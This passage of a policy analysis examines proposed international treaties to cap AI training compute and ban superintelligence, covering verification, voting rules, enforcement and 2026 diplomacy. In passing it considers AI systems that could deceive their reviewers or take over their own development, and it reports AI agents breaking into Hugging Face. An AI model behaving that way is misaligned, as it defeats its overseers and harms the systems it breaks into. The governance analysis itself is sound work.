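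A sudden discovery could upset the schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would equal almost two of these steps at once, so the treaty would need a way to lower the limit within days.

The first few steps would cover scales at which developers have already trained models, so the parties could practise the procedure before much depended on it. Each approval would also reward companies for safety work within a few years, so they would not have to wait decades for a single decision. But a hostile state would have a new chance to obstruct the process at every step.

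Evidence from one step is useful for the next only while the new models resemble the old ones. At some point a threefold increase might produce a system that could deceive its reviewers or take over its own development, and reviewers could not tell from a good record at lower levels where that point was. Some proposals therefore include a ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti, that would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example, permitted capability would pass that level after four and a half years. A treaty could let the limit rise to such a ceiling through routine findings and require a formal amendment to go any higher. That would make the ban on ordinary frontier models conditional and the ban on superintelligence nearly permanent.

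## Which bodies would decide, verify and enforce

A training limit that rises in steps works only if somebody can assess the scientific evidence for each step, decide whether to tighten or lift the limit, check that developers comply, and stop those who don't. International bodies already do each of these jobs for other dangers, but none does all four. Keeping the scientific assessment separate from the decision is sensible, because governments would fight over every seat on a panel whose findings automatically lifted a ban.

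### What existing bodies can do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than for governments, and publish yearly assessments meant to inform policy without prescribing it. In July 2026 they warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that by September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the panel was describing the safeguards as "unravelling".

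António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Shared evidence would be valuable in a dispute between rivals, but the panel cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model. National institutes have more access to the models. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the minister said that Britain's AISI had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, pointed out in the same debate that AISI depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. A treaty's scientists would need a legal right to examine unreleased models, such as the prototype behind July's break-in.

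The usual model for checking compliance is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its 35-country Board of Governors can find that a country has broken its inspection agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, but the IAEA cannot force a country to admit inspectors. When it asked for a special inspection of suspected North Korean sites in 1993, based partly on other countries' intelligence, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

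The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger right of entry on paper. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another party's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no party used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite an accusation in return.

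| Job | Closest existing model | What it can do | What an AI ban would need as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | UN scientific panel on AI | Give every government the same assessment | Access to unreleased models and developers' records |
| Decide to restrict or lift | International Whaling Commission | Change limits by a three-quarters vote | Decisions within days |
| Check compliance | IAEA and OPCW | Inspect declared and suspected sites | Ways to tell what a chip is computing |
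| Respond to breaches | UN Security Council | Order sanctions or authorise force | A way to act when a permanent member is the violator |

Only some of the IAEA's methods would work for AI. Its inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after somebody handled the material there. A training run leaves no such trace, and the finished model fits on a few hard drives.

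### A council of two or a council of fifteen

MIRI's researchers have proposed two very different decision-making bodies. In the draft treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, an Executive Council of 15 would supervise a new agency. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected members from different regions. No member would have a veto, and most decisions would need only a majority. With a quorum of ten, as few as six votes could change the training limit.

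In the later draft, Scher and colleagues give control to an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China but can add members. Everything the council initiates needs consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. They argue that no AI agreement can work without these two countries, and that a small council can respond faster. They compare it to the Board of Governors, but that board has 35 member governments and usually decides by majority, so it is a weak precedent for a council of two.

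The rules greatly affect how easily a limit could change. The table gives the chance that a particular change passes if every council member has the same chance of favouring it and each decides independently.

| Votes needed | Each member 30% likely to agree | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both members of a council of two | 9% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| 8 of 15 | 5% | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
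| 10 of 15 | 0.4% | 15% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 8 of 15, with vetoes for five members | 0.15% | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| All 15 | Almost 0 | 0.003% | 0.5% | 21% |

Real governments vote in blocs, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the table shows why the choice of rule is contentious. If most governments came to believe that superintelligence was safe, a 15-member council deciding by majority would almost certainly raise the limit, even if a well-informed minority thought this was a fatal mistake. If the five permanent members had vetoes, the council probably would not raise it.

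A high voting threshold is a cautious rule for lifting a ban, but both drafts also apply it to lowering a limit. Better algorithms loosen a fixed limit every year, so deadlock weakens the ban. In a council of two, either government could cause a deadlock by refusing every reduction. The head of the technical body could cut the limit at once in an emergency, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

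It would be better if lowering the limit were easier than raising it. If either member of a council of two could lower the limit but both had to agree to raise it, and each was independently 50% likely to favour a change, the chance of a cut would be 75% and the chance of an increase 25%. Scher and colleagues already apply this principle to individual training runs. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. In the earlier draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. But a government could cut the limit just to hurt its rival's companies, so a treaty might require both governments to confirm a cut after, say, a year.

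Under the 15-member version, an exception for a single medical model would take two-thirds of the council, but raising the limit for everyone would take only a majority. A company that failed to get its exception could therefore lobby to raise the limit instead.

Under the later draft, the two council members, the United States and China, could together amend the agreement for every party. Other governments could recommend amendments but not vote on them. A country such as Brazil would have to accept inspectors and chip controls, yet the two leading AI powers could lift the ban without its consent. The earlier draft protects such a country much better, because any party could block an amendment to the main text by voting against it. But the United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty under which eight other governments could change the limits on their research. A workable compromise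 might be to relax the ban only if both powers and a majority of the other parties agree.

Taiwan is a further difficulty because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a possible model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

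### Finding the chips

Verification under both drafts starts with hardware. Each party would have to find every group of chips on its territory with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a facility declared to the other parties.

Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. The power figures below are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

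| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Less than 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably easy for intelligence agencies |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Harder still |

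Satellites can identify the largest sites by their transmission lines, electrical substations and waste heat. The smallest cluster in the table, with 16 chips, draws only about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. The 1,000-chip cluster is the worrying case because it could break the main limit in under two weeks, and inspectors might not be able to find it.

For smaller clusters, authorities would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover purchases and rewards for owners who come forward. Records have gaps, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Just 10,000 H100s in one secret building, a tenth of the lower estimate, could carry out a banned training run in little more than a day.

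Both drafts give parties 120 days after the treaty enters into force to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, which looks too short. In their appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. They expect the rest to take two years. A party could therefore do everything they think feasible and still be in breach. The deadline for small clusters should match the two-year estimate, especially if a breach can lead to military action.

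Each party would then register the location, type and quantity of its chips, with serial numbers where it had them, and update the register every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until somebody certified that they had been destroyed, because a chip reported as scrapped is easy to repair. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

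New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors at these companies could follow chips from the factory to a declared data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

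### Watching what the chips do

A declared data centre could still train a forbidden model, so the parties would need to know what its chips were computing. The easiest distinction is between training a new model and running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables that allow a chatbot to answer questions but make large-scale training impractical. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

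Inspectors could do much of this today in person, but not remotely. Chips could in principle carry secure hardware that reports their location and workload, or that stops them from running without permission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand attacks by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. They are more hopeful about fitting devices to existing chips, which they think might take one to two years. Until then, they would require chips that nobody can verify to be switched off, with inspectors confirming that they stay off.

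The line between training and running a model is also getting less useful. In a growing share of training, a model attempts problems and learns from the results, so much of the computing looks like ordinary use. More seriously, an existing model could do forbidden research without further training. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time were not obviously capable of contributing much to superintelligence, which made this problem easier to set aside. That view is hard to maintain after METR's October finding on how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic. Inspectors would now have to check what people were asking existing models, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody has shown that a foreign inspectorate could do the same for AI research without reading a great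 deal of private material.

Military data centres are also a problem. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive verification at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. This may be the only way to get generals to agree, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at such a site.

### Challenge inspections and whistleblowers

If a party suspected a hidden site, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles as they left. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows much longer, up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country. Even so, a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish most of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 24 hours. That is too little time to move a warehouse of chips, but enough to copy a model and wipe the records.

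The newer draft's voting rule is a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, and the draft doesn't bar members from voting on inspections of their own territory. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections at home. Under the draft published with If Anyone Builds It, eight of the 15 members could approve an inspection, or fewer if some were absent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspection proceed unless a large majority votes to stop it, which would suit an AI treaty better than either draft's rule.

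Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If intelligence agencies had a list of 500 suspicious buildings and no reason to suspect one more than another, 20 inspections would have a 4% chance of reaching the right one, so inspectors would need tips about where to look.

Some evidence of violations could come from insiders. Both drafts would void any contract that stopped employees from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and oblige parties to offer them asylum. If a secret project had 200 staff, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, that would fall to about 18%. The countries where these protections matter most are the least likely to honour them, so the offer of asylum abroad is probably the most useful. Neither draft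 includes cash rewards, because other governments might see them as paying people to betray their country.

Restrictions on research would be the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work. The earlier draft also lists monitoring their "whereabouts", but the later one omits that word. An inspectorate could manage several thousand people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and a new method could come from someone who neither works at a leading company nor attends those conferences.

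### Export controls and sanctions

The draft treaty would deal with countries that stay outside it mainly by denying them hardware. Parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to any non-party, and would need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips. They could also stop non-parties from renting computing power or using AI models online.

These controls also reward countries for joining, since members could buy chips and run them under supervision. That arrangement suits most governments, because they have no prospect of building superintelligence anyway. The controls would work less well against a country that can make its own chips. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, and the scale of smuggling shows that such controls can be widely evaded even when a determined government enforces them.

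Beyond export controls, parties could freeze assets, refuse visas, restrict trade and ask the UN Security Council to act. The Security Council can order every UN member to apply sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order. The two countries most likely to build superintelligence are both permanent members, so either could block sanctions against itself. Sanctions also work slowly, while an AI project might need only a few months. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its nuclear test in 2006 and has kept building weapons.

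### The clause on attacking AI projects

Article XII is the most contested provision in both drafts. It would let a party take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the treaty was trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the rules. These actions could include sabotaging computers remotely, seizing chips, or bombing a data centre. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The attacker would have to announce its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties would agree not to retaliate.

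Scher and colleagues argue that states will attack projects they consider intolerable regardless of any treaty, and they cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. A government that believed its rival was about to kill everyone would not feel bound by a rule against force. If Scher and colleagues are right, stating the threat openly should deter more projects and would let the treaty limit the attacks.

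The legal basis for using force is weak, however. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept a right to act against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack, and its developers may have no hostile purpose. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A new treaty could not override these rules, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. It also could not take away the rights of a country that never joined.

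The drafts also set a low threshold for action, because they presume that any unauthorised training run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. On a literal reading, a country outside the treaty could qualify as a target if it trained a model with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. An attack would still have to be proportionate, and bombing such a project surely wouldn't be. But the drafters could remove the doubt by requiring evidence of a much larger run, or of capabilities the council had already judged catastrophic.

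Escalation is the strongest practical objection to enforcing the ban by force. Suppose analysts think a secret project has a 2% chance of producing superintelligence, which would then carry a 20% chance of catastrophe. Destroying the project would remove a 0.4% risk. If its owner had nuclear weapons and the attack carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the attack would be the greater danger unless the AI catastrophe would be more than two and a half times as bad. If the project instead had a 20% chance of success, the attack would remove a 4% risk, which is greater than the risk of nuclear war. Leaders would have to judge these odds quickly from intelligence that might be wrong, as it was when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

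Force can also stop the inspections it is supposed to support. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Within weeks, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors knew less about its nuclear programme than before. An AI project might recover faster than a nuclear one, because copies of a model stored elsewhere would survive the bombing of a building.

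In both drafts, the Executive Council reviews each Protective Action. Under the consensus rule, the Council would apparently need American agreement to find an American strike disproportionate. Smaller states have good reason to see this as a licence for two governments to use force against everyone else. Their sovereignty would suffer even if they left the treaty, because they would have to give up or disable their large chip clusters during the notice period and could still be attacked afterwards.

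Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that might make force less necessary. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's AI data centres, or the parties could fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments. They could also put the most important data centres in third countries. Lord Markham, a Conservative who opposed a one-sided moratorium in the Lords, also wanted Britain to investigate kill switches and offer any that worked to the world. Using a shutdown switch is much less likely to start a war than firing a missile, but the switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and engineers have yet to build one that a hostile state could not disable.

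### Britain's answer on a moratorium

Many governments now support international oversight of frontier AI, but far fewer people in power support prohibiting superintelligence. The British debate shows how a government can favour oversight without a ban.

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate shows the speakers about evenly divided. Hunt cited Cold War arms control agreements as evidence that rivals can make treaties in bad times. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium "the only safe way forward", and Baroness Foster wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones offered the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for quick agreement. He wrongly said that every country signed it within two years;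 universal ratification took until 2009.

The sceptics had different reasons. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would obstruct it. After talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on giving AISI legal powers to test models. Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it while the West held back.

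Markham's argument is weaker today than it may become, because a frontier training run still takes a large data centre and many megawatts of power, which al-Qaeda does not have. He will be right if better algorithms cut the requirement to a few hundred chips. He was also attacking a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium. She said that Britain regulates most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators, and described AISI's research and the country's work with international partners. She also argued that being competitive in AI would keep Britain safest. Clement-Jones had already objected that regulating use makes no sense for a system that nobody can control once it exists. In September the government declined to back Sobel's bill, which Figueiredo says was intended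 as a first step towards international rules.

### The United Nations and the great powers

The same month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control, Aguirre reports. The declaration could imply a ban, because a government that promises to keep AI under control has in effect promised not to build a superintelligence if nobody can control one. But a government could equally decide that an off switch and a human supervisor were enough, and keep building.

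In his last address to the General Assembly's leaders, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That month he had gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The day after Trump's speech, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of these proposals would stop a company from training a larger model. Aguirre asked for more, including licences before development and a halt to AI that improves itself.

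Trump has been more willing to talk to China directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a September summit had produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". An incident channel would be useful for a future treaty, since the two governments would have to exchange warnings under any of the designs above, but it doesn't commit either of them to a limit on AI.

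Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

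Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He wanted shared ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier AI and safeguards that match its risks. He didn't ask for a ban on superintelligence. In the same speech, Xinhua reports, he repeated his call for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, so he probably chose the milder word "framework" deliberately.

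Many poorer countries want more AI, as well as safer AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips that several countries could share. It would be very hard to persuade poorer countries to accept a ban that left all computing power with two governments. Shared pools could fit a treaty well, because a few large regional data centres are easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones, and access to them would give countries a reason to join.

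Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to get governments to meet the deadline he set.
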